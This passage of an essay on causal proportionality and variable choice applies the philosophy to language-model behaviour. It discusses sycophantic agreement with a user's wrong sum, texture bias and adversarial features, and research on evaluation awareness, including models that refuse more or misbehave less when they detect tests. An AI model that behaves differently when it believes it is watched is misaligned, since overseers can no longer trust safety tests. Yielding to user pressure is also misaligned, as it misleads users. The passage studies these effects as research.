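Woodward points out that methods for discovering causes from data also depend on keeping distinct variables separate. Even if color and tickling are independent overall, they are correlated among pigeons that pecked, because a pigeon that pecked without seeing red is more likely to have been tickled. An engineer can reason the same way about the model's bad replies. If the user was only reporting someone else's belief, the prompt is more likely to have contained an order or examples, so she has reason to look for them.

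Different explanations of a high rate after prompt 1 would let her do different things. Suppose the prompt came with no order to agree and no examples.

| Explanation | What the engineer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompt 1 rather than prompt 8 | Change the title, the "please" and the owner of the belief all at once |
| The user's own belief rather than someone else's | Reword the belief and leave everything else alone |
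| At least one of own belief, order and examples, rather than none | Make sure that all three are absent, without knowing which was present |
| Own belief was present, the order and examples were not, and any one of them is enough | Reword the belief in this case, and look for the other two in other cases |

Franklin-Hall considered explanations with several variables and argues that they would not help her opponents. If whole networks of causal claims can be compared, she argues, the most detailed network will be preferred, because it can be used to answer the most questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Red would then no longer be preferred over finer descriptions.

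Woodward responds by comparing only explanations that someone can actually produce. The physicist Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, yet he said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, even though it presumably follows from that theory. He lacked an explanation that showed what superconductivity depends on. For the same reason, the complete function from prompts to replies does not by itself explain a language model's reply.

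Woodward also claims less for high-level explanations than Franklin-Hall demands. Once we know whether the chip is red, its exact shade makes no further difference to pecking, so an explanation that cites red is no worse than one that cites the shade. He doesn't argue that the explanation citing red would be better if we could produce both. His argument justifies using the coarser variable, but it doesn't meet her challenge to show that some high-level explanations are superior.

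### When distant values have the same effect

Clause (b) of P has a separate problem, which Shapiro and Sober (2012) raise in *Against proportionality*. The clause requires that a cause include no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. In their example, as Woodward describes it, Y depends on a numerical variable X, and X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6, while other values of X give other values of Y. X did not have to be 3 for Y to be 6, so the clause has the seemingly absurd implication that X = 3 did not cause Y = 6.

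Clause (b) only ranks explanations, so it doesn't have this consequence. But it does imply that something is wrong with the variable X, since changing X from 3 to 22 leaves Y the same. Woodward agrees that this criticism is misguided, and P* no longer requires a one-to-one match between values of X and Y. A function that gives the right Y for every X represents the dependence completely, even if many values of X give the same Y.

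Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes more likely to repeat a wrong sum as the user insists on it, until further insistence makes it less so:

| Times the user asserts the sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the model repeats it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Clause (b) is a reason to merge one assertion and six assertions into a single value, and the causal partition does merge them. An engineer who knows only that the user made the claim "once or six times" can predict the rate, 0.4, but not what would happen if she deleted one of the assertions. The rate would fall to 0.1 if there had been one assertion and rise to 0.5 if there had been six. Keeping the number of assertions as the variable avoids this problem, though it also keeps one distinction that makes no difference to the rate.

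A drawback of dropping clause (b) is that P* then gives no reason to prefer "red or not red" to a complete list of shades with a rule for which ones cause pecking. Blanchard is not convinced that Shapiro and Sober's example justifies giving up this preference, and he regards the explanation that cites red as more economical. The sink-down theorem does not settle the matter. The claim that shade is a determinate cause implies less on its own than the same claim about red, but with the rule added it also implies the claim about red.

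In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock defends the more detailed format. For the 32-pound picture that fell, he separates a statement of what happened, which gives the picture's weight, from a rule that the hook fails above 20 pounds. Because the rule shows what made the difference, the statement can be as exact as we like. He also has a practical reason to use the exact weight: it determines the cost of shipping the picture, whether he can lift it and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it, while "heavier than 20 pounds" is useful only for the original hook.

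Woodward largely agrees. He accepts that a causal model with several effects may need a finer cause variable than any single effect requires, and he suggests applying proportionality to groups of variables instead of single pairs of cause and effect. In the earlier example with three possible replies, "please" would have to stay in a causal model that covers both the tone of the corrections and whether the AI repeats the wrong sum.

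## When a rougher description is good enough

So far the eight prompts have had only two rates, 0.8 and 0.1, so it was easy to see which prompts belonged together. A real model's rates would rarely match so neatly. Suppose that a user's claim to be a professor adds 0.03 to the rate, whoever holds the belief:

| | User claims to be a professor | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own belief | 0.83 | 0.80 |
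| Someone else's belief | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The causal partition groups prompts together only if their rates are equal, so it now has four groups instead of two. If "please" added another 0.01, there would be eight. Each further feature with a small effect could double the number, so ten such features, together with whose belief it is, could produce 2,048 groups.

The number of groups a researcher finds also depends on how many runs she can do. She needs about 1,340 runs of each kind of prompt before the difference between 0.83 and 0.80 reaches twice its standard error. With 100 runs of each she would probably keep two groups, and with 10,000 she would have to put the 0.83 and 0.80 prompts in separate groups. The two-group description is nearly right in either case, but to defend it she needs a way to measure how much it leaves out.

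### Measuring the loss

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, use a causal version, in which an experimenter sets the first variable:

I(C; E) = Σ q(c) · P(e | do(C = c)) · log₂[P(e | do(C = c)) / P(e)]

The sum runs over every value c of the cause and every value e of the outcome. Here q(c) is how often the experimenter sets the cause to c, and P(e) is the overall probability of e. In the original table, with all eight prompts equally likely, the model repeats the sum with probability 0.45. For "own belief" the formula gives:

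0.5 × [0.8 log₂(0.8/0.45) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.55) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.45) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.55)] = 0.397

A yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 0.45 has 0.993 bits of uncertainty, so knowing whose belief it is removes about 40 percent of that uncertainty. The rest comes from randomness in the model's replies, which no description of the prompt can remove.

| Variable | Number of values | Bits, original table | Bits, professor adds 0.03 |
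|---|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt | 8 | 0.397 | 0.395 |
| Own belief and professor together | 4 | 0.397 | 0.395 |
| Own belief | 2 | 0.397 | 0.394 |
| Social pressure (own belief, professor or both) | 2 | 0.135 | 0.146 |
| Professor | 2 | 0 | 0.001 |

Kinney and Lombrozo define the information lost in moving to a coarser variable as the difference between the two figures. A coarsening is lossless if the difference is zero and lossy otherwise. Moving from the exact prompt to "own belief" is lossless in the original table. In the altered table, it loses 0.0013 bits, about a third of 1 percent of the information the exact prompt provides. In the original table, moving to "social pressure" loses about two thirds of the information.

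A coarsening is lossless only if all the values it merges give the outcome the same probabilities, so the causal partition is the coarsest lossless description. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, use a parallel result for physical systems that change over time. If we group two histories of a system whenever they give the same probabilities for its future, we get the coarsest grouping that keeps all the information the past holds about the future, apart from exceptions of probability zero. They conclude that such groupings are partly subjective, because an observer chooses which quantities to observe, and partly objective, because the system's dynamics then determine which grouping predicts those quantities best. For a lossy description, the observer must also choose how much loss to accept.

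The number of bits is an imperfect guide to that choice because it depends on the mix of prompts. If only one prompt in ten stated the user's own belief, that variable would carry 0.163 bits in the original table, even though every rate would be the same. The bits for separate variables also can't be added together. In the original table, "professor" and "match", the variable that earlier replaced "own belief", each carry no bits alone but together carry all 0.397.

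### The objection from useful losses

In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a commentary on one of Woodward's books, Kinney and Lombrozo object that his criterion never recommends a lossy description. Woodward prefers the variable that represents more of what the effect depends on, so his criterion favors the four-valued variable over "own belief" in the altered table, however little the professor matters.

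Kinney and Lombrozo give the example of smoking. Suppose that smoking 20 Marlboros a day for ten years carries a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking 20 cigarettes a day of any other brand. A variable that distinguishes the brands is then more proportional than "smoker or non-smoker". But someone who wants to avoid lung cancer should simply not smoke, and doesn't need to know about the brands to do that. Since Woodward treats the way people actually reason as evidence about how they should reason, Kinney and Lombrozo think he ought to allow for less proportional variables in cases like this. He could do that by weighing simplicity against proportionality, or by revising the proportionality criterion itself.

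When they wrote the commentary, they knew of no study that directly tested whether people accept lossy descriptions in general causal claims. They later ran six. In the first, 450 people read a report on a fictional insect, mushroom or rock. In the insect version, larvae grew up in warm or cold tanks that were either humid or dry. Blue wings developed in 1 percent of larvae from cold tanks and 70 percent of those from warm, dry tanks. Different participants saw different percentages for warm, humid tanks. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include various claims in a summary, including that a warm tank causes blue wings and that a warm, humid tank causes them.

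| Blue wings in warm, humid tanks | Bits lost by mentioning only warmth | Participants who rated the coarser claim higher |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 36% |
| 85% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 98% | 0.06 | 10% |

On average, participants rated the coarser claim higher when it lost no information, and the detailed claim higher when the coarser one lost 0.06 bits. At a loss of 0.01 bits, the difference was not significant. The results were similar in a second experiment with 483 people and losses of 0, 0.04 and 0.11 bits, even though participants rated the coarser claim before they saw the detailed ones.

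The third experiment tested a rival explanation, that people prefer whichever cause makes the larger difference to the effect's probability. Kinney and Lombrozo wrote some scenarios where this difference changed while the information loss stayed at zero, and others where the loss changed while the difference stayed fixed. They found that people's ratings varied with the information loss.

These results show that people weigh brevity against information, but the preference for brevity is mild. Even when the coarser claim lost no information, only about a third of participants rated it above the detailed one, although the task was to write a summary, where we'd expect brevity to count. The loss from ignoring the professor in the altered table, 0.0013 bits, is smaller than any nonzero loss tested in the experiments. The experiments don't show whether people are right to accept a given loss.

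Woodward replied in a comment on the commentary that when he wrote that coarse variables can absorb fine ones "without a significant loss", he had in mind cases with practically no loss. Temperature and pressure, for example, capture virtually everything about a thin gas's molecules that affects its other large-scale properties. He agrees that people often make real trade-offs and says he had not tried to account for them. Some trade-offs are between goals of inquiry. For example, "Smoking causes lung cancer" is less exact than a probability for one brand and one kind of person, but it applies to many more situations. Others come from limited resources, such as the time and effort needed to acquire information, remember it or explain it to someone else. He doubts that there is one correct way to weigh these considerations, and he thinks that merely attributing a utility function to each person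 would not add much to the theory.

### A decision about the example model

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, start from a utility function, which gives a number for how much an agent values each combination of cause and outcome. They put two values of a cause in the same group if both have the highest expected utility, or if neither does. In their smoking example, an agent chooses between Marlboros, another brand and not smoking, and the outcome is the age at which the agent dies. Not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, Marlboros 1,772 and the other brand 1,729. Neither brand has the highest expected utility, so they go in the same group, although the causal partition would separate them because their effects differ slightly.

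Kinney and Watson also group outcomes differently from Chalupka and colleagues. In the example, dying before 50 and dying after 90 are equally likely under each of the three choices, so Chalupka and colleagues' method would merge them into one outcome. Kinney and Watson merge two outcomes only if the agent values them equally whatever the cause, so they keep these two separate.

Suppose a company uses the example model, with the professor effect included, and loses 10 cents each time the model repeats a wrong sum. The company can rewrite every message into any of the eight forms before the model receives it. The expected loss is 8.3 or 8 cents for forms that state the user's own belief, 1.3 cents when a professor reports someone else's, and 1 cent when an ordinary user does. Only prompts 7 and 8 have the lowest loss, so Kinney and Watson's rule puts them in one group and the other six in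 another. This grouping is the "social pressure" variable, which did badly as a general description of the model. It is enough for choosing the best form, even though it groups a loss of 1.3 cents with one of 8.3. If the company could reword beliefs but not delete titles, the variable would not help with a professor's message, because both forms the company could choose count as social pressure.

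Suppose, more realistically, that the company can't control what users write but can pay for a calculator check that always prevents the mistake. It should then check a message whenever 10 cents times the rate exceeds the price of the check. Kinney and Lombrozo measure a variable's usefulness by how much better the agent's best choice turns out, on average, when the agent knows the variable's value before choosing. The table shows the company's average cost per message when it makes the best choice it can with what it knows.

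| What the company knows about each message | Bits about the outcome | Cost if a check costs 2 cents | Cost if a check costs 1.2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.000 | 1.200 |
| Whether there is social pressure | 0.146 | 1.750 | 1.150 |
| Whose belief it is | 0.394 | 1.575 | 1.175 |
| The exact prompt | 0.395 | 1.575 | 1.150 |

If a check costs 2 cents, the company should check messages with a rate above 0.2, which are those that state the user's own belief, so it loses nothing by ignoring whether the user is a professor. At 1.2 cents the cutoff falls to 0.12, and it should also check messages from professors who report someone else's belief. "Social pressure" is now as good as the exact prompt for deciding which messages to check, although it carries little more than a third as much information as "own belief". Using "own belief" instead would cost an extra 0.025 cents per message,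 or $250 per million messages.

Kinney and Lombrozo prove that if an agent's only aim is to predict the outcome's probabilities, and its accuracy is scored logarithmically, the value of the information lost in a rougher description equals the number of bits lost. For a company with a different aim, losing a few bits can matter a great deal, and losing many can make no difference.

Reporting research findings in variables chosen this way would be a mistake, though. A change of 0.8 cents in the price of a check reversed which of two variables was better, and another company will have different prices. If researchers publish the four rates, readers can merge them to suit their own decisions, but they can't recover the rates from the merged variable alone.

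### Stability

A description may also have to work in circumstances that the researcher did not test. Stability, one of Woodward's criteria for choosing variables, is the extent to which it does. Kinney and Lombrozo repeat Woodward's example of a gene variant that causes dyslexia. The variant makes a large difference to whether a child learns to read if schools do nothing about early reading problems, but much less if they treat dyslexia. The link between smoking and lung cancer is far more stable.

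Stability and proportionality can favor different variables. Suppose the company measured its rates in a chat product and then used the same model in a tutoring product, where a claim to be a professor lowers the rate by 0.03 instead of raising it. The user's own belief still raises the rate by 0.7.

| | Chat | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Own belief, professor | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Own belief, not a professor | 0.80 | 0.80 |
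| Someone else's belief, professor | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Someone else's belief, not a professor | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In chat, where the company took its measurements, the four-valued variable is more proportional than "own belief" because it captures the effect of the title. With checks at 1.2 cents, a rule based on the four-valued variable costs 1.15 cents per message, and a rule based on "own belief" costs 1.175 cents. If the company uses both rules unchanged in tutoring, the four-valued rule still costs 1.15 cents, because the company pays to check professors' messages, which are the safest there. The "own belief" rule costs 1.025 cents. The extra detail therefore saves 0.025 cents per message in chat but adds 0.125 cents in tutoring.

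The company could restore the finer account by adding the product as a variable. This works for products it has already tested but not for one it hasn't built.

Kinney and Lombrozo propose measuring stability by information loss too. The relation between C and E is more stable with respect to a background condition B when leaving B out loses fewer bits about E. In their experiments, participants treated a claim that omitted a background condition much like one that used a coarser cause. But the measure can mislead. Suppose a background condition raises both of the original rates by 0.1, from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.9 and 0.2. The effect of the user's belief is 0.7 with or without the condition, so it is perfectly stable. Yet if the condition is present half the time, leaving it out loses 0.014 bits, because the condition itself influences the rate. It's better to report how the effect varies across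 backgrounds.

### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward justifies coarse descriptions by a relation he calls conditional irrelevance. Fine variables are irrelevant to an outcome, conditional on coarse ones, if they affect the outcome but intervening on them makes no further difference once we fix the coarse ones. In the original table, the exact prompt makes no further difference to the rate once we fix whose belief it is.

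Woodward admits that cases in which the fine details never matter may be uncommon, and he allows weaker ones, in which the details matter only for rare values or outside the range that normally occurs. In a gas, for example, all but a measure-zero set of the molecular arrangements with the same temperature and pressure give the same large-scale behavior.

The professor's 0.03 is a different kind of departure because it is small but affects half of the prompts. Woodward accepts that leaving out such small influences may partly reflect a judgment about the advantages and disadvantages of doing so, but he points out that their smallness is a fact about the world.

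The rarity of exceptions is less reassuring in a language model than in a gas, because a user can type any prompt but nobody can steer a gas into one of its exceptional states. Suppose that, in the original table, one in 10,000 prompts that report someone else's belief contains an odd phrase that makes the model repeat the sum every time. Ignoring the phrase loses less than 0.0002 bits, much less than ignoring the professor does. But a hostile user who discovers the phrase can put it in every message, and then the average over ordinary prompts won't help predict what the model will do.

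Coarse variables are adequate for explaining some systems but not others. Woodward cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that a simple computer model can reproduce the flow of a fluid while omitting most of what its particles do. If fine details always mattered, they write, we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer. They call this possibility "model chaos". Whether a language model's replies can be described coarsely also depends on the model, and a simple explanation may not exist.

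### When every low-level detail is available

Woodward defends coarse explanations partly by arguing that nobody can produce the finest ones. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, his later view no longer penalizes needless detail, so causes described in terms of fundamental physics satisfy proportionality best. They are left out of the comparison only because we never know the exact physical state of anything, or the exact laws.

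This argument doesn't apply when a researcher has a language model's weights. She can save every weight and every activation (the numbers the network computes on the way to a reply), change any of them and run the model again. Calculation is also an obstacle in physics, where Woodward notes that physicists can't calculate essential properties of protons from the theory of quarks with their usual approximation methods. But a computer calculates a language model's output from its weights every time the model runs.

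He could reply that a record of this calculation is not an explanation, because nobody can read off from it what the reply depends on. A typical model with 8 billion weights uses each of them about once for every word or word fragment it processes. A printout of that arithmetic for prompt 1 would not show that deleting the title lowers the rate by 0.03 and that changing the owner of the belief lowers it by 0.7. To find that out, the researcher would have to run other prompts and compare the results. But Woodward also says that someone can exhibit a derivation even if no human can follow it. If so, the printout, together with the printouts for the other seven prompts, would seem to qualify.

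Activations can be conditionally irrelevant even when we have full access to them. Whether they make any further difference once we know whose belief it is depends on the model alone, and access makes this easier to check. But this supports only Woodward's claim that a coarse explanation can be no worse than a fine one. Where the fine details matter a little, as the professor does in the altered table, the coarse explanation is a little worse, and its defender has to appeal to the difficulty of using the detail.

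Stability is a better reason to prefer the coarse description, and it applies even when the fine one takes no extra work to get. Further training can change nearly all of a model's weights, so an explanation that cites particular weights may not apply to the next version. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found the effect of the user's own belief in all seven models they tested, each with different weights. Someone could explain each model's behavior in terms of its own weights, but would still need the coarse variable to say what the seven have in common.

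Not every coarse variable generalizes well. Wang and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues got very different results for authority, and nobody has yet explained why, so that variable may be as specific to particular models and wordings as a list of weights is to one network.

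## Input differences that models respond to and experimenters overlook

A researcher who has precisely measured the effect of authority may still have missed the feature that changed the model's outputs. A model responds to a difference between inputs if intervening on that difference changes its distribution of outputs, whether or not people have a word for it. The best-known early cases of models responding to something other than the variable under study came from image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "car".

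### Shape and texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers recognize objects by shape, as people do and as many researchers had assumed classifiers did, or by texture. Ordinary photographs can't test this, because a photographed cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. The team used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to separate shape from texture. They made 1,280 pictures this way from 16 categories, including one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They showed the pictures to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

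Excluding answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1 percent of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2 and 42.9 percent. Researchers had shape in mind as the variable, but the networks apparently distinguished pictures mainly by texture. This depended heavily on the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, it chose the shape 81 percent of the time.

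Later work has disputed the conclusion, mainly because style transfer changes more than texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that style transfer also covers the background with the texture and carries over color and pieces of outline. The human participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

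Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy networks and people kept. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83 percent when they cut each picture into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a finer grid, which also breaks up small parts of the object, it kept only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 percent.

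This suggests that the network was responding to local shape, which the contrast between "shape" and "texture" does not isolate. Even the original textures contained some local shape, since the texture for "bottle" was a picture of many bottles side by side. The two experiments also measure different things. A network might choose texture when the cues conflict because texture fills the whole picture, yet still depend mostly on local shape in normal photographs.

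Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the conflicting pictures are hard to recognize. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement about the textures was only 0.29. The shape score doesn't show how often a network identifies neither the shape nor the texture. A network that identifies the shape in 8 percent of pictures and the texture in 2 percent gets a shape score of 80 percent, the same as a network that identifies the shape in 80 percent and the texture in 20 percent. When Kim and colleagues let networks answer with any ImageNet label, the networks named the shape in 4 percent of the conflicting pictures and the texture in 21 percent, on average.

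### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. With images, the change can be too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that classifiers make these errors because they use faint patterns that really help to predict the category. Researchers had mostly treated such errors as glitches before then.

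In their definitions, a feature f gives every image x a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it remains useful when an adversary makes the worst allowed small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

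The experiment that separated these patterns from visible content went as follows:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a different category, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
3. Put the altered image into a new training set with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on that set and test it on normal, correctly labeled images.

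Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, where guessing gives 10 percent accuracy. When they chose the false labels at random, the new network reached 63.3 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained normally. Visible features might have contributed slightly, because the alterations could have strengthened them a little in favor of the false label.

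A second version makes that explanation implausible. In it, every dog had the label "cat", and every other category likewise had one fixed false label. A network that learned from the visible content would label dogs "cat" in the normal test and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned the correct categories from the imperceptible patterns, even though the visible content consistently matched the wrong ones.

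In normal photographs, the visible object and the faint patterns occur together. Replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat changes both, so an experimenter who did this would attribute the whole change in the classifier's answer to the visible animal.

### Telling tests from real use

Safety tests of language models involve a similar assumption. An experimenter might vary how dangerous a request is, record whether the model refuses, and assume it would respond the same way to a real user. That assumption may be false if the model can distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness.

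*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models distinguish tests from real use. The researchers gave models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. A transcript's score is the share of answers that label it a test. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is chance. Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's line of models the newest had the highest.

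A measure of whether models can tell tests from real use may partly capture something unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues had six models each judge real-use transcripts written by all six. On average, judges labeled 41 percent of transcripts by Claude Opus as tests, compared with 53 percent of those by GPT models and 60 percent of those by Gemini models. The identity of the model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25 percent of the variance in the scores. The experimenter's variable was "test or real use", but the judges were also responding to the writer's style, which became visible because every model judged transcripts by every writer. The effect remained even when up to nine of the last messages were replaced with the judge's own text.

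Li and colleagues regard their measure as an upper limit, since a model that can't tell tests from real use when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The measure doesn't show whether a model considers during a test that it might be in one, or whether it acts on its conclusion.

### Benchmark format

Researchers can also look for the distinction inside the network by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported that probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts and concluded that models may readily identify current deception tests as artificial.

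Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, suspected that probes that classify prompts as tests or real use respond to layout. Test prompts usually come from benchmarks, with rigid templates such as four lettered options, while real prompts are loosely written messages. She therefore varied a prompt's layout separately from whether it was a test. She had a language model rewrite real users' messages as benchmark questions, and for casually written test prompts she used the opening lines of dialogues from a test of conversational reasoning. The table shows how often a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as a test.

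| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmarks and real chats only | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0% | 100% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real use, casual format | 0% | 0% |

The usual probe, in the middle column, responds to a prompt's format, not its source. Rewriting real messages in a formal, academic tone without the template left its result at about 0 percent, so the probe was responding to the rigid layout rather than the style of language. Devbunova had also matched the lengths of the benchmark and casual prompts in the original training data.

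The right-hand column is weaker evidence that the model distinguishes prompts by whether they are tests. The opening line of a dialogue may not look like a test on its own. The second probe could have succeeded by learning which collections the prompts came from, since each has its own typical topics. Devbunova acknowledges that some of her categories are only proxies.

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word. To find out whether the difference between tests and real use affects a model's behavior, researchers have to change that difference and observe whether the behavior changes.

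### Changing the cue

The simplest intervention is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes an experiment that put different short notes before otherwise identical prompts. One note announced a formal safety evaluation, and another described ordinary deployment. A third mentioned only that the company logs responses to improve its service, which helps distinguish the effect of being tested from that of being monitored. Compared with the deployment note, the test note raised the paper's measure of behavior by 13.8 for harmful prompts and 3.9 for benign ones, averaged over four models and six languages.

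Telling a model that it is deployed does not ensure that it treats a test as real. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models given instructions describing a deployment setting still assigned a probability of 15 to 55 percent to being in an evaluation. With no instructions, the probability was about as high or higher. The paper suggests that the wording of the prompts revealed the test and overrode the stated setting. In interventionist terms, the experimenters set what the prompt claimed about the setting, but this did not fix the variable they wanted to control, which was the model's belief about whether it was being evaluated. If behavior had stayed the same, they could not have concluded that evaluation awareness has no effect.

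Researchers can also steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations, or subtracting it, as the model writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models and scored the models' replies from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness. At least 93.9 percent of each model's replies scored 0, and a prompt's probe score barely predicted the reply's score. Yet steering along the probe's direction raised the average reply score by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the four models they steered. So a pattern that barely predicts a behavior in observed data can still change it under intervention. The vertical bar was the opposite case, since it predicted a neuron's firing without affecting it.

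Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, examined the finding that models refuse more often when they write in their reasoning that they are being tested. In four models, they compared each neuron's activity in sentences that mentioned a test with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed the 5,000 neurons that differed most at their average values from the rest of the reasoning. Before this change, models mentioned tests in 12.6 to 51.8 percent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterward, they did so in at most 1.4 percent. Fixing a matching set of random neurons had little effect.

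Refusals also fell in one of the models, QwQ-32B. This is weak evidence that the belief in a test caused the refusals, because they also fell in runs where the model had never mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues estimate that the written remarks account for only 4 to 10 percent of the decrease. Many of the neurons also directly push the model toward refusing. One promotes words such as "refuse" and "avoid", and another promotes "probe", "test" and "careful". When Feng and colleagues fixed the same neurons but preserved their contribution to refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned while mentions of tests stayed rare.

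The experimenter's variable was whether the model says it is being tested. The model seems to respond to something closer to whether the request is suspicious, which influences both its remarks about testing and its refusals. If the explained shares of the decrease don't overlap, roughly 40 percent of it remains unexplained. That remainder could come from awareness of testing that the model doesn't write down, or from other effects of changing 5,000 neurons.

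The same caution applies to a result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Anthropic's researchers steered the model against internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. It may have behaved well before because it detected the tests, but the result would be the same if those features restrain misbehavior in some other way.

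"Aware of being tested" may also be too coarse a variable. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's *abilities* from remarks that the user is testing its *limits*. In the model Qwen3-32B, compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher after the first kind of remark. An experimenter who counted both as awareness would get an effect that depended on the mixture, as with total cholesterol. The cues that prompt awareness may need to be separated too. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that awareness depends on the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated awareness, even in capable models.

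### Searching without a fixed list

All of these experimenters had to think of a rival variable before they could test it, but a search can propose candidates instead. For text, a researcher sorts prompts into two piles according to what the model did, then asks another language model to describe how the piles differ. It might answer "more messages in pile A end with a question" or "users in pile A mention a job title". The researcher then checks each suggested feature on prompts that weren't used to generate it, and keeps the features that are clearly more common in one pile.

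She can't stop there, because in the earlier logs self-described professors state the wrong sum as their own belief more often than other users do. If one user in ten claims to be a professor, the two features divide the conversations as follows.

| Candidate | Conversations where the model repeated the sum | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user states the sum as their own belief | 82% | 11% |
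| The user claims to be a professor | 21% | 4% |

The search would return both the professor's title and whose belief it is as candidates, and the title is five times as common in the bad conversations. To test them, the researcher changes each one separately in fresh prompts, keeping the rest fixed, and runs the model again. The rate of bad conversations changes only when she changes whose belief it is. She also needs a control for the incidental changes that any rewriting introduces.

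If an experimenter checks 200 features that have no effect, about ten will pass a test at the 5 percent level by chance, so any features that pass need to be retested on new prompts. This kind of search can also miss a feature whose effects in different products cancel out, because that feature will be equally common in both groups of prompts.

This method's greatest limitation is that it yields only candidate differences that someone can put into words. It would not have found the patterns in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who searched directly for small changes to images that altered the classifier's answer. Feng and colleagues searched activations by ranking neurons, which also requires no prior list of candidates. Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned set, can also supply internal candidates. These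 methods can find distinctions that have no name, but the researcher then has to work out what those distinctions are.

### Artifacts or real features

One objection is that such features are artifacts that a careful researcher should remove instead of explaining. This objection is fair when the experiment created the difference, as style transfer may have done by covering the background with texture.

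It can be hard to tell whether a feature that a model responds to is peculiar to that model. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which appear to be blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both can exist. They cite another researcher's adversarial examples, which were designed not to fool other models, and from which a new network could not learn to classify well. New networks could learn to classify well from the altered images that Ilyas and colleagues made. When they trained five kinds of network on such images, the kinds that learned the most were the ones that the original adversarial examples fooled most often, which would not happen if those examples exploited a blind spot in only one model.

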